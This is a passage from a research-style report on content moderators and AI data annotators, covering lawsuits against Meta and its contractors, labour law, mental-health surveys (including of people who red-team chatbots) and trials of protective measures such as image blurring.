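Workers in several countries have taken these complaints to court, but judges have mostly ruled on preliminary questions. The table separates the claimants' allegations from the courts' decisions.

| Case | Main allegations | Decisions so far | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US moderators against Facebook | Psychological harm from graphic content | No trial verdict | Settled in 2020 |
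| Daniel Motaung against Meta and Sama, Kenya | Human trafficking, poor conditions, union-busting | Kenyan courts can hear the case | Ruling postponed in February 2026 |
| More than 180 moderators against Meta, Sama and Majorel, Kenya | Unfair dismissal, blacklisting | Kenyan courts can hear the case; interim orders on jobs and care | Ruling postponed in February 2026 |
| 30 former workers against Meta and Sama, Kenya | Forced labour, unfair conditions, unlawful secrecy terms | None reported | Pending in August 2026 |
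| The FIST union against Meta and Telus, Spain | Layoffs in retaliation for legal claims | None reported | Awaiting judgment in September 2026 |

The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'* notes that Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle the US case with moderators. The case ended without a ruling on the facts. The size of the settlement suggests that Facebook took the claims seriously, but companies also settle to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial.

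Motaung, a former Facebook moderator from South Africa, filed the first Kenyan case in May 2022. According to a BBC report reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, he says he earned about $2.20 an hour and that the job advertisements gave no warning of the extreme content. Sama called his allegations inaccurate. Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no authority over companies based in the United States and Ireland. The labour court rejected this argument partly because Meta earns advertising revenue in Kenya, according to a March 2026 summary of the litigation by Toussaint Nothias of New York University.

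The second case began in March 2023, after Sama closed its moderation centre and Meta moved the work to another outsourcing firm, Majorel. The moderators allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. Meta replied that it had never employed them. A judge provisionally held that Meta was their true employer, partly because they used Facebook's software to review content. He also ordered Meta to provide medical and psychological care. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases could go ahead.

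A client that writes detailed rules, supplies the list of labels and times each decision controls the work closely, even if an outsourcing firm pays the wages. Under the judge's reasoning, each of these practices could give workers further evidence that the client is really their employer. No court has yet issued a final judgment on this argument in a case against Meta.

The moderators have also lost some rulings. After settlement talks failed in 2023, they asked the court to hold Meta in contempt over the interim orders, but a judge declined, as The Star's *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) reports. He was due to rule on both Kenyan cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings to an unspecified date, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). Nearly four years after Motaung sued, no court had decided whether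 his account of the working conditions was true.

Some of the pay allegations are easier to check. Several moderators told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that they earned 60,000 shillings, or $414, a month for eight-hour days. Assuming 22 working days a month, that is about $2.35 an hour, close to Motaung's figure. The moderators say in court papers that colleagues in other countries earned $18 to $20 an hour. This difference is only the moderators' claim, although Odongo writes that the documents "show" it.

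The newest Kenyan case concerns Sama's work for Meta after Sama stopped moderating content. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, describes the workers' court filings. One man says that he saw only sexual content on his first day, though this was not in his job description. He alleges that some of the material involved children and that, when he protested, the company gave him a secrecy agreement to sign. The workers later labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses, and the man lost his job in April 2026.

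The claimants attached documents to support parts of their account. One set out a seven-hour schedule with a 46-minute break and 28 minutes for well-being. By 14 January 2026, the working day was eight hours and 26 minutes, with a 30-minute break. An exit form barred departing employees for five years from discussing the company or their work. If genuine, these documents are good evidence about hours and secrecy, but they don't establish the more serious allegations of abuse and forced labour. The denials by Meta and Sama that Muthoni quotes concern the older case brought by moderators.

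The size of the claim is uncertain. Muthoni reports that the 30 workers want 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), or 100 million each, but 100 million each would total only 3 billion. Odongo, writing in the same newspaper a month later, attributes the 3.6 billion claim to almost 190 moderators and seems to combine two cases. Sources also differ on who demanded a $1.6 billion fund. An Associated Press report in Daily Excelsior, *Facebook content moderators in Kenya call the work ‘torture’*, attributes the demand to the moderators, whereas Nothias places it in a separate lawsuit on behalf of victims of hateful content during Ethiopia's civil war.

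Telus cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona, Spain, in 2025 after Meta ended its contract there. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), the union FIST told a court that more than half of these workers had already taken legal action over wages that varied with the language they worked in. FIST wants the court to cancel the layoffs, which it says were retaliation. Meta and Telus say the reasons were economic, and the main unions had agreed to the redundancy package.

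Tonneau and colleagues' cost estimate relied on the same kind of pay differences between languages. If courts required equal pay for people doing the same job in the same office, a platform could save money through these differences only by placing the work in different countries.

Scale AI faces lawsuits in the United States from workers who accuse it of failing to pay them, wrongly treating them as contractors, or exposing them to traumatic material without adequate safeguards. Some say they had to converse with a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone. Scale AI declined to discuss the cases but told AFP that it warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. Workers who are paid only for completed tasks may still be reluctant to stop, because they would lose income.

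### What labour law requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put its requirements into national law. It covers platforms that use automated systems to organise paid work, including work done entirely online. If the facts indicate that a platform controls how someone works, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. This could help annotators whom platforms treat as independent contractors, because employees usually have rights to a minimum wage and paid working time.

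The directive also regulates automated management. Platforms must tell workers how software monitors and evaluates them. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker has a right to written reasons. For employees, platforms must assess these systems' risks to health, including mental health, and must not use them to put workers under undue pressure. An annotator who lost access to work because of a low accuracy score could demand an explanation, and employees might be able to challenge a strict 50-second target.

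The directive does not set a wage or limit how much graphic material annotators see, and limiting that exposure would still require other laws. Its presumption of employment adds little for people already employed by an outsourcing firm, as the Barcelona moderators were, and its rules on automated management apply only if the firm meets the definition of a platform. The directive also covers only work done within the EU, so it would not apply if a German company sent the same task to Nairobi.

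Kenya has no law on data annotation, according to AFP, but general employment law applies. When Sama made its staff redundant in 2026, it issued notices under the Employment Act of 2007. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argues that workers now have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits from their work remains at a distance, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

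## Surveys and clinical reports on psychological harm

Workers who sue or talk to journalists have described insomnia, post-traumatic stress and lasting distress, but their accounts can't show how common these problems are. Psychologists have tried to measure this with questionnaires and, occasionally, clinical interviews.

### Conditions and questionnaires

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) relive a traumatic event through intrusive memories or flashbacks, avoid reminders of it and feel constantly on edge. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) explain in *I've Seen Enough* that the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, recognises trauma from repeated or extreme exposure to the details of terrible events. Exposure through a screen counts only if it is part of someone's job, so a moderator who reviews videos of child abuse can qualify.

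Secondary traumatic stress refers to symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder in people who witness or hear about others' suffering. Researchers often measure it together with vicarious trauma, which also changes how people see themselves and the world. Burnout is exhaustion, cynicism and a loss of effectiveness after prolonged stress at work. It doesn't require exposure to trauma, so an annotator could burn out from labelling clickbait.

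| Questionnaire | What it measures | Range | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDS-5 | PTSD symptoms | 0–80 | 27.5 or more suggests PTSD |
| PHQ-9 | Depression | 0–27 | 10 or more suggests major depression |
| CORE-10 | General distress | 0–40 | 10 or less is the non-clinical range; 13 or more is associated with depression; 25 or more is severe |
| Secondary and Vicarious Trauma Scale | Both kinds of indirect trauma | 17–85 | None |
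| Short Warwick-Edinburgh scale | Wellbeing | 7–35 | 19.5 or less is low; 27.5 or more is high |

The best-known burnout questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, has no agreed clinical cut-off, and the surveys described below didn't use it.

### Why a score is not a diagnosis

A questionnaire adds up symptoms, but a diagnosis also depends on their cause, how long they have lasted, how much they interfere with daily life and whether another condition explains them better. Gauthier and colleagues used both questionnaires and diagnoses with 19 content moderators in the Seattle area, and compared the moderators with 26 data labellers and technology support workers whose jobs were not expected to involve distressing material.

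| | Moderators | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Above the PTSD questionnaire cut-off | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 5.3% (one person) | 0% |
| Above the depression questionnaire cut-off | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 15.8% (three people) | 0% |

Eight people in the comparison group scored above the cut-off for depression, but the interviewers diagnosed none of them with a current mood disorder. Questionnaires often produce such false positives when a condition is fairly rare. Suppose 5% of moderators have PTSD, and a questionnaire flags 90% of them and 15% of the other moderators. Nearly 19% of all moderators would score above the cut-off, but only about a quarter of those would have PTSD.

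Gauthier and colleagues also report that interviewers rated moderators' PTSD symptoms as slightly more severe than the comparison group's, averaging 5.6 against 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 80. Both averages were below clinical levels. The difference is hard to interpret because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which meant all 19 moderators but only one of the 26 people in the comparison group. The other 25 were scored as zero, so the difference mainly reflects who had a qualifying trauma. On the questionnaire, the two groups' PTSD scores did not differ significantly.

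### Two surveys of moderators

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. They wanted to test whether the results of an earlier survey by Spence and colleagues, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, would hold in a clearly defined group. The earlier team had recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and encouraged them to share the link with colleagues, so that survey's response rate is unknown.

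| | Earlier survey | 2025 replication |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the CORE-10 | 188 | 160 |
| Men | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Average age | 34 | 30 |
| Average time in the job | 52 months | 21 months |
| Most common location | Europe | Asia |
| Healthy range on the CORE-10 | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| CORE-10 score of 13 or more | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

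Spence and DeMarco conclude that the earlier results mostly held. The result for low wellbeing did, but moderate to severe distress was ten percentage points less common in the replication. One possible reason is that moderators who felt harmed by their work were more willing to answer the earlier survey. The company's moderators may also have had easier work, since half of them saw distressing content once a month or less.

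Researchers sometimes overstate these figures. In the earlier survey, 93.1% of moderators scored outside the healthy range, a group that includes people with low or mild distress, but *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) reports that 93.1% had moderate to severe distress.

Even the correct figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group. The company's moderators averaged 10.7 on the CORE-10, while Spence and DeMarco cite an average of 4.7 in a general population sample. They also cite a study in which 17.2% of students had moderate to severe distress. Neither group resembles the moderators, who are men around 30 and mostly live in Asia. Other office workers in the same countries would be a better comparison, though some of their jobs are stressful too. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

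### Exposure and coping

Moderators who often saw distressing material had worse mental health. In the replication, 30 of the 46 who saw it daily (65%) had at least mild distress, compared with 39 of the other 114 (34%). After adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job, Spence and DeMarco found that daily exposure was associated with a CORE-10 score about 4.5 points higher than weekly or monthly exposure. Scores differed little between weekly or monthly exposure and rarer exposure. The harm seems to be concentrated among people who see such material every day, rather than rising steadily with exposure.

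The causation could also run the other way, because a moderator who already feels low may find more of the same material distressing. In the earlier survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. They infer that a good working environment protects people, but distressed people may also see their colleagues as less supportive.

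Spence and DeMarco measured three coping styles with the Brief-COPE, a 28-item questionnaire. Problem-focused coping means acting on the source of stress or planning what to do about it, and moderators who did more of this had less distress, less secondary trauma and better wellbeing. Avoidant coping, such as denial or substance use, was associated with worse scores on all three. Emotion-focused coping includes seeking comfort from others. The paper's results section is contradictory about this style, linking it first to lower distress and then to higher distress.

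A person may drink because the work is distressing, so these associations don't show that a change in coping style would help. Gauthier and colleagues followed their American participants for three months and found that avoidant coping at the start predicted worse PTSD and depression scores at the end. But their analysis does not appear to adjust for initial symptoms, so the people who avoided problems may already have been unwell.

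Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On average, they spent three hours a day on distressing material, and two-thirds dealt with the physical or sexual abuse of children. About 26% scored above the cut-off for PTSD and 48.5% above the cut-off for depression. The researchers contrast the depression figure with international estimates that 2% to 10% of people have major depression over a year. But those estimates come from diagnostic interviews, whose results can differ greatly from those of questionnaires, as they did in Seattle.

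Hours of exposure did not predict symptoms in either of Gauthier and colleagues' samples. This doesn't mean that longer exposure is safe, because few participants were heavily exposed. Most spent four hours a day or less on distressing material, possibly because their employers set limits.

### The Barcelona case

*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman who came to a psychiatric clinic in Barcelona in 2022. She had no relevant psychiatric history and had worked for five years as a moderator, viewing material that included sexual assault and paedophilia. For a year she had experienced daily panic attacks, intrusive images, insomnia and vivid nightmares. She feared intensely for her son's safety and avoided being with him. Her symptoms interfered with her ability to work, and most of them persisted despite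 psychological treatment and an antidepressant.

The psychiatrists diagnosed PTSD, noting that the illness followed the exposure and that its content matched what she had seen. Her fear for her son, for example, makes sense in someone who had repeatedly watched children being abused. The case is good evidence that moderation can contribute to serious illness in a person with no known history of it, and that the illness can be hard to treat. It can't show how often this happens, since the clinic saw her only because she was ill. The published account is also very short and doesn't describe how the psychiatrists ruled out other causes.

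### Annotators who label text for AI systems

Teams that hire people to label text for AI systems have used much simpler measures. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had contractors rate the toxicity of text written by language models. The researchers periodically asked these annotators whether the work harmed their wellbeing more than similar tasks without negative language. In their most negative answers, 30.2% of annotators said "much more", 32.1% "a bit more", 26.4% "the same" and 11.3% "less". These percentages correspond to 16, 17, 14 and 6 people out of 53, although the paper mentions a pool of 49 annotators.

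*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes a later DeepMind project on a chatbot called Sparrow. In one task, people in the UK tried to make the chatbot break a rule, such as a ban on threats. In another, they read conversations and judged whether the chatbot had broken a rule. They answered a similar question about wellbeing after tasks that involved rules about harm. Participants reported a worse effect than ordinary work in 12 of 533 surveys on the first task (2.3%) and 13 of 209 on the second (6.2%). The researchers were surprised by the difference from the 2021 study.

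Part of the gap probably comes from how the two teams counted. Welbl and colleagues surveyed annotators after their first 100 labels and then about every 2 hours and 45 minutes, so most people answered several times, and one bad session was enough to put them in a negative category. The Sparrow team counted every survey on the first task. Suppose each annotator answers six surveys, each with a 15% chance of a negative answer. If the answers are independent, 62% of annotators will give at least one negative answer. In practice, the same few people would probably give many of the negative answers, which would make the effect smaller.

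Counting surveys rather than annotators can't easily explain the whole gap. If each survey had a 2.3% chance of a negative answer, an annotator would need to complete about 42 surveys to have a 62% chance of giving at least one, which would take around 113 hours on DeepMind's 2021 schedule. This explanation may not apply to the second Sparrow task, because the paper describes the 209 as raters, who may have answered once each.

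The answer options also differed. Sparrow's annotators could say they had not seen any harmful language, and 106 of the 120 people in the pilots for the first task did so. If the same share chose that answer later, only about 62 of the 533 surveys came from people who thought they had seen harmful language. Twelve negative answers would then be about 19% of those surveys.

The Sparrow material was probably milder as well. Welbl and colleagues included extra text that software had scored as toxic, up to 30%, whereas many Sparrow conversations contained nothing harmful. For example, annotators found a violation in only 9% of the conversations they checked for threats. The Sparrow team also limited how often annotators could see certain harms, mixed harmful topics with harmless ones and let people skip tasks. The researchers suggest that the mixing and skipping helped, but they did not test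 this. Skipping offers less protection to someone who has to read a conversation first, and two annotators said they had skipped one about sex because it made them uncomfortable.

Respondents in both studies compared the work with other tasks, so "much more" could mean a serious effect, or a slight one if the other tasks had none. Neither study measured illness.

### People who provoke harmful output

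The first Sparrow task is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the weakness. Unlike moderators, who judge material that somebody else made, testers have to invent requests, often by imagining what a malicious person would want, and then read and record the results. Pendse and colleagues argue that this active role creates a separate risk of moral injury, which is guilt or shame at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's beliefs.

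The argument that red-teaming can cause psychological harm relies largely on analogies. American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for the amount of violence they had experienced. In a virtual-reality experiment, people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. The stress was weaker but still present when the character communicated only by text. The experiment is closer to red-teaming than combat is, because no one gets hurt, but it found stress during a session, which is very different from a lasting illness.

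Testers report some of this guilt. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested models, and interviewed 22. One tester read white supremacist blogs to learn their style of writing. The study found that testers could feel worse about themselves the better they were at provoking harmful output. Another tester found it reassuring to use a prepared list of prompts, because someone else had thought of them. A Sparrow tester wrote, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said", and added that they did not believe those things. The Sparrow team then changed its instructions to say that it understood this.

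These accounts support the idea of moral injury, but they don't show how common it is. Only nine people in Zhang, Amores and colleagues' survey tested models, and five of them also did moderation or labelling. Testers spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful material, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40. Comparing testers with the other workers would mix the effect of producing harmful material with the effect of seeing less of it.

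*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) provides more direct measurements of psychological effects, taken from participants who tested models for bias against their own group using stereotypes about South Korea's regional universities. Their distress and awareness of stigma rose and their regard for their group fell, but their personal self-esteem and positive mood stayed about the same. Participants who performed better again tended to suffer more psychological harm. Because the insults they provoked were aimed at their own group, the results don't separate the effect of provoking insults from the effect of being their target.

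Other evidence is mixed. In the Sparrow project, people who only read conversations reported a worse effect more often than people who provoked the chatbot (6.2% against 2.3%), though the tasks differed in other ways. Pendse and colleagues write that testers in a project at the AI company Anthropic felt positive about their work, but Anthropic's wellbeing survey in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) covered people who reviewed finished conversations. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there was still little research on testers' mental health. Researchers could separate the effects of the two tasks by randomly assigning some people to provoke harmful output and others to read the same conversations.

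### Whether detailed guidelines add to the strain

A detailed guideline could make distressing work worse if annotators have to look at an item repeatedly to check every criterion, concentrate on details they would rather ignore, and worry more about making mistakes. None of the surveys compared people who worked under longer guidelines with people who worked under shorter ones, and the experiments on instructions measured agreement, accuracy or time rather than distress.

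There is some indirect evidence that repeated viewing does harm. Zhang, Amores and colleagues found that people who worked with content for longer without a break slept worse, with a correlation of 0.43, and that weekly hours of exposure had a weaker link with sleep. The effect of a guideline would depend on how a company sets its targets. Hou's annotators reported spending roughly three-quarters more time on each tweet when they used detailed criteria. If they had to meet a quota of items, they would spend far longer looking at harmful material, whereas a fixed shift would keep their total exposure the same but have them see fewer items and look at each one more closely.

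The effect of close attention on annotators is not established. Someone who has to outline a wound or check a video frame by frame might remember the image more vividly. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who tended to think in pictures had more severe PTSD symptoms, which fits this idea. But the American sample showed no clear link, and thinking in pictures is a personal trait, not something the guideline requires. A technical question, such as whether a particular area of skin is visible, might instead help an annotator keep some distance from the scene.

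There is better evidence about pressure in general than about fear of error. Moderators may have to classify more than 95% of items correctly, according to a 2019 Washington Post article that Spence and colleagues cite. Spence's *What helps content moderators cope with the job?* also mentions the pressure of quotas for accuracy and for the number of actions taken, but in a general description of the job, not as a finding from interviews. In the earlier survey, moderators who felt bad about taking breaks had more distress and secondary trauma, but they weren't asked whether they feared making mistakes or found the policy confusing.

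A clear rule might reduce that fear, because annotators can predict the expected answer more easily than under a vague standard. But a long list of exceptions creates more ways to be wrong. A company could test this by adding a few questions about stress to its next trial of a revised guideline.

### Who is missing from the surveys

*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent attempts to measure or improve reviewers' wellbeing, and little consensus about what to measure. None of the surveys above tested people before they started the job. In the Seattle interviews, 58% of moderators and 27% of the comparison group had a past diagnosis of major depression. Moderation might have caused some of the moderators' illnesses, or people with a history of depression might have been more likely to take the job. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological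 outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months, but they were using a psychological support programme throughout.

Surveys of current staff also miss people who have left, so they understate the harm if distressed moderators are more likely to leave. Suppose 30 of 100 new moderators become seriously distressed, and half of those leave, along with 10% of the others. Of the 78 who remain, 15 are distressed, so a survey would find a rate of 19% instead of 30%.

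People who stay may also choose not to answer. The replication's 80% response rate reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The true rate of moderate to severe distress at the company could be from about 20%, if none of the roughly 40 moderators who didn't respond had it, to about 40%, if all of them did.

Employers usually control researchers' access to moderators. In the replication, company staff passed the survey link to the moderators, and the company doesn't want the data shared. Gauthier and colleagues contacted their international sample through contractors, and Zhang, Amores and colleagues relied partly on technology companies and their suppliers. Companies with good working conditions are probably more willing to help, and those facing claims for trauma have a legal reason to refuse.

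Moderators may also answer cautiously, even in an anonymous survey. In the replication, 31% had at least some concern about the confidentiality of the company's wellbeing service, and they reported more distress than the rest. If they had similar doubts about the survey, the true rate of distress could be higher than the reported rate. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by recruiting new moderators through unions instead of employers, testing them before their first shift, and continuing to survey them after they leave.

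## Trials of measures to protect annotators

Meta lets Facebook's moderators blur images or view them in greyscale. Outsourcing firms offer counselling and resilience training, and research teams often limit how much harmful material their annotators see in a day. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested some of these measures, mostly in sessions of less than an hour, but others are used mainly out of custom.

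### Blurred and greyscale images

*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on Mechanical Turk workers, few of whom had moderated content before. Participants learned guidelines modelled on Facebook's and judged whether 32 images broke them. Twenty-four of the images showed disturbing subjects such as torture, dead bodies and animal abuse. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to see the images unaltered, in greyscale or blurred. In the second, 365 people chose a format themselves.

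Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind uninvited, which psychologists call an intrusion.

In the first experiment, mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. The format explained 1% or less of the variation in mood, anxiety and number of intrusions. The researchers calculated that the results were 10 to 25 times more likely if the format made no difference than if it did. People who saw blurred images had 42% more intrusions than those who saw unaltered ones, but the margin of error ran from 6% fewer to 112% more.

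When people could choose, 70% kept the images unaltered, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. People who chose altered images had about as many intrusions as those who didn't (8.8 against 9.2) but found them more distressing, by 0.31 standard deviations. Lewitzka and colleagues think this is probably because more sensitive people chose the altered images. Their negative mood rose slightly less, by 0.18 standard deviations. This difference was not statistically significant, but a small benefit is still possible.

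Most of those who chose greyscale nevertheless said it made the images less upsetting, as did about half of those who chose blur. A company that only asked its moderators whether the tool helped could easily conclude that it worked.

Participants could still recognise obvious violations, and on average identified between 13.4 and 13.7 of the 14 clearest ones in every format. This check favoured the altered images, because the researchers had replaced or adjusted images that people couldn't make out when blurred, and had excluded anyone who missed more than three of the 14. It also left out the ten borderline images, where small details are more likely to matter.

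Earlier tests had been more encouraging. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), Karunakaran and Ramakrishan studied moderators at Google who reviewed ordinary images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. Positive mood rose among the 76 who switched to greyscale images and fell among the 37 who switched to blurred ones, which they found irritating. Neither change affected negative mood. The moderators knew that the format had changed, so they may have expected to feel better. Easier work in the second two weeks could also have improved their mood.

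*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) compared six designs on Mechanical Turk. Each worker sorted nine images as sexual, graphic, safe or other, then said how they would feel about doing such work as a job.

| Design | Accuracy compared with unblurred images | Would feel emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 points | 19% |
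| Strong blur, adjustable with a slider | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal an area | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal an area | +0.4 points | 18% |

Revealing a small area of an image by hovering the mouse over it preserved accuracy and significantly reduced the exhaustion people expected. The slider significantly improved positive mood. None of the interactive designs reduced negative mood, and clicking itself seems to have been tiring. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 30 to 38 people, and people who have seen nine images cannot know how a year of the work would feel.

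In Das and colleagues' hover design, people controlled the blur on each image, whereas Lewitzka and colleagues' participants made one choice for the whole task. The sense of control may explain any benefit of the hover design, for which the evidence is promising but weak. There is fairly strong evidence that a uniform blur or greyscale does little to improve mood or reduce intrusions in a single session. Professional moderators might respond differently to either approach over months of work.

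### Softened text and mental techniques

Hate speech can't be blurred the way images can, because the harm comes from its meaning. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a tool that hides the name of the targeted group and rewrites offensive phrases more mildly. In one version, moderators can click to see the original words. Eighty people, divided into four groups, moderated 100 comments for a fictional news site. Those who used the tool felt no less tired or upset afterwards than the control group, though in interviews they described it as a buffer. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group.

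Some guides for journalists recommend imagining a pane of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. In *No evidence of protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to do this during a moderation task and compared them with 102 who were not given this advice. The two groups averaged 9.4 and 9.9 intrusions, and the technique had no detectable effect on mood or anxiety either.

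Other guides suggest concentrating on details such as clothing instead of faces. Three experiments in *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) tested this advice indirectly. In two, some people judged what the images showed while others judged their composition. Judging composition led to more intrusions in one experiment and made no difference in the other. In the third, people who simply looked at the images felt worse afterwards than people who made decisions about the content. Deciding whether an image breaks a rule therefore doesn't seem to add to the harm of seeing it, but the experiments did not compare short guidelines with long ones.

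Tests of pleasant images and videos have produced conflicting results. In *Awe versus aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) had over 300 experienced moderators judge 200 invented text posts, and showed them baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks. The pictures did not help, and according to McDonough and colleagues they increased stress. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports that mixing in positive videos significantly reduced negative emotions among people moderating video, as did making the footage look like a cartoon. The participants and material differed too much between the tests to show why only the second succeeded. The first test used experienced moderators, so its result is more relevant to a company's existing staff.

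### Resilience training at TaskUs

The longest study, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, covers a training programme at the outsourcing firm TaskUs. The firm's own researchers surveyed 311 moderators, mostly in Southeast Asia, whose main job was to review highly graphic material. Coaches and licensed mental health professionals ran regular sessions on skills such as calming the nervous system. TaskUs paid moderators for the time, and attendance was 80% to 90%.

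All 311 moderators completed surveys in their first three months and again after five to ten months in the job, but only 131 completed a survey after 11 to 16 months. The surveys ran for 18 months, but at the last stage moderators had been in the job for less than 14 months on average. The table gives average scores for the 131 moderators who took part at every stage.

| Measure | 0–3 months | 5–10 months | 11–16 months |
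|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Burnout (10–50) | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Satisfaction from helping others (10–50) | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.7 | 35.1 | 34.9 |

Secondary traumatic stress did not change significantly. The other three measures worsened slightly between the first and last stages, by 0.19 to 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers also conclude that general stress did not significantly worsen over the whole period, but they could not test this because nobody answered those questions at both stages. The average general stress score, on a 40-point scale, was 12.0 for the people who answered at the first stage and 15.1 for those who answered at the last.

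Drop-out may have made the results look better. The 180 people without a third survey had an average burnout score of 19.4 at the second stage, compared with 17.7 for those who completed it (calculated from the published averages). This gap is larger than the whole rise in burnout among those who completed the third survey. Some of the 180 had joined too late for a third survey, and the researchers don't know how many had left the company.

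The researchers suggest that the training contributed to the moderators' stability over the year, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether moderators without the training would have been just as stable. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological resilience, which could explain the low initial scores.

The researchers argue that it would be unethical to withhold support from people at risk. A company could avoid this problem by giving everyone the training but randomly choosing who starts first. *Reducing intrusive memories after trauma via an imagery-competing task intervention*, a trial among British intensive care staff, used this design. It gave 86 people with frequent intrusive memories of work a short digital task intended to compete with mental images. In the fourth week, those who had started immediately had a median of one intrusive memory, compared with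 ten for those still waiting. This is much stronger evidence of benefit than the moderation studies above provide. However, intensive care staff witness events in person, and the task might not work as well for moderators, who see new material every day.

### Measures that rest on custom

Research teams that build safety datasets usually adopt simpler precautions. For *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, annotators received 50 items a day and attended a daily 15-minute wellbeing session. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends daily limits, a clear way to opt out, mental health resources and sharing difficult items among the team. These precautions are sensible, but neither source compares annotators with and without them.

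Warnings are probably the most common measure. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026) reports telling annotators what kind of song lyrics to expect, and the four annotators for *Directed Social Regard* (2026) signed a consent form. Warnings may not make the material easier to see. Lewitzka and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Instagram's warning screens made viewers anxious beforehand without softening their reaction. But warnings do let people refuse the work. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a crowd worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide without having agreed to see them.

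The right to stop is just as important for consent. Participants in *Activating the Annotator* (2026), who read posts designed to seem hateful, could withdraw at any time. This right protects people only if they can afford to use it. According to Stanford HAI's article, distressing tasks may be the best paid ones available to an annotator, so a company that wants people to use the right should offer other work at the same rate.

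The surveys described earlier give some indirect support for breaks and rotation. They linked long stretches without a break to worse sleep, and daily exposure to more distress. If one annotator in a team of five handled all the distressing items, about 2.0 of the five would be distressed at the rates Spence and DeMarco found (65% for people with daily exposure and 34% for the others). If the five annotators each handled these items one day a week, and all had the lower rate as a result, the figure would be 1.7. This assumes that daily exposure causes the whole difference, which the survey can't establish.

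Counselling may help people who are already unwell, even if it doesn't prevent illness. The studies of image alteration and resilience training don't test this. To find out, a company would need to compare distressed annotators who received counselling promptly with similar people who received something else, and measure how well each group recovered.

### How detailed guidelines get in the way

Blurring may not protect annotators when a policy depends on a small visual detail. TikTok's "inverted V" item requires the annotator to see the area of the body that a blur would hide. The hover design would expose less of the rest of the image, but the annotator would still have to examine that area. Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Large-Scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models*, make the general point that moderators often can't see enough of a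 blurred image to understand it. Greyscale would similarly make it harder to apply a rule that depends on recognising blood.

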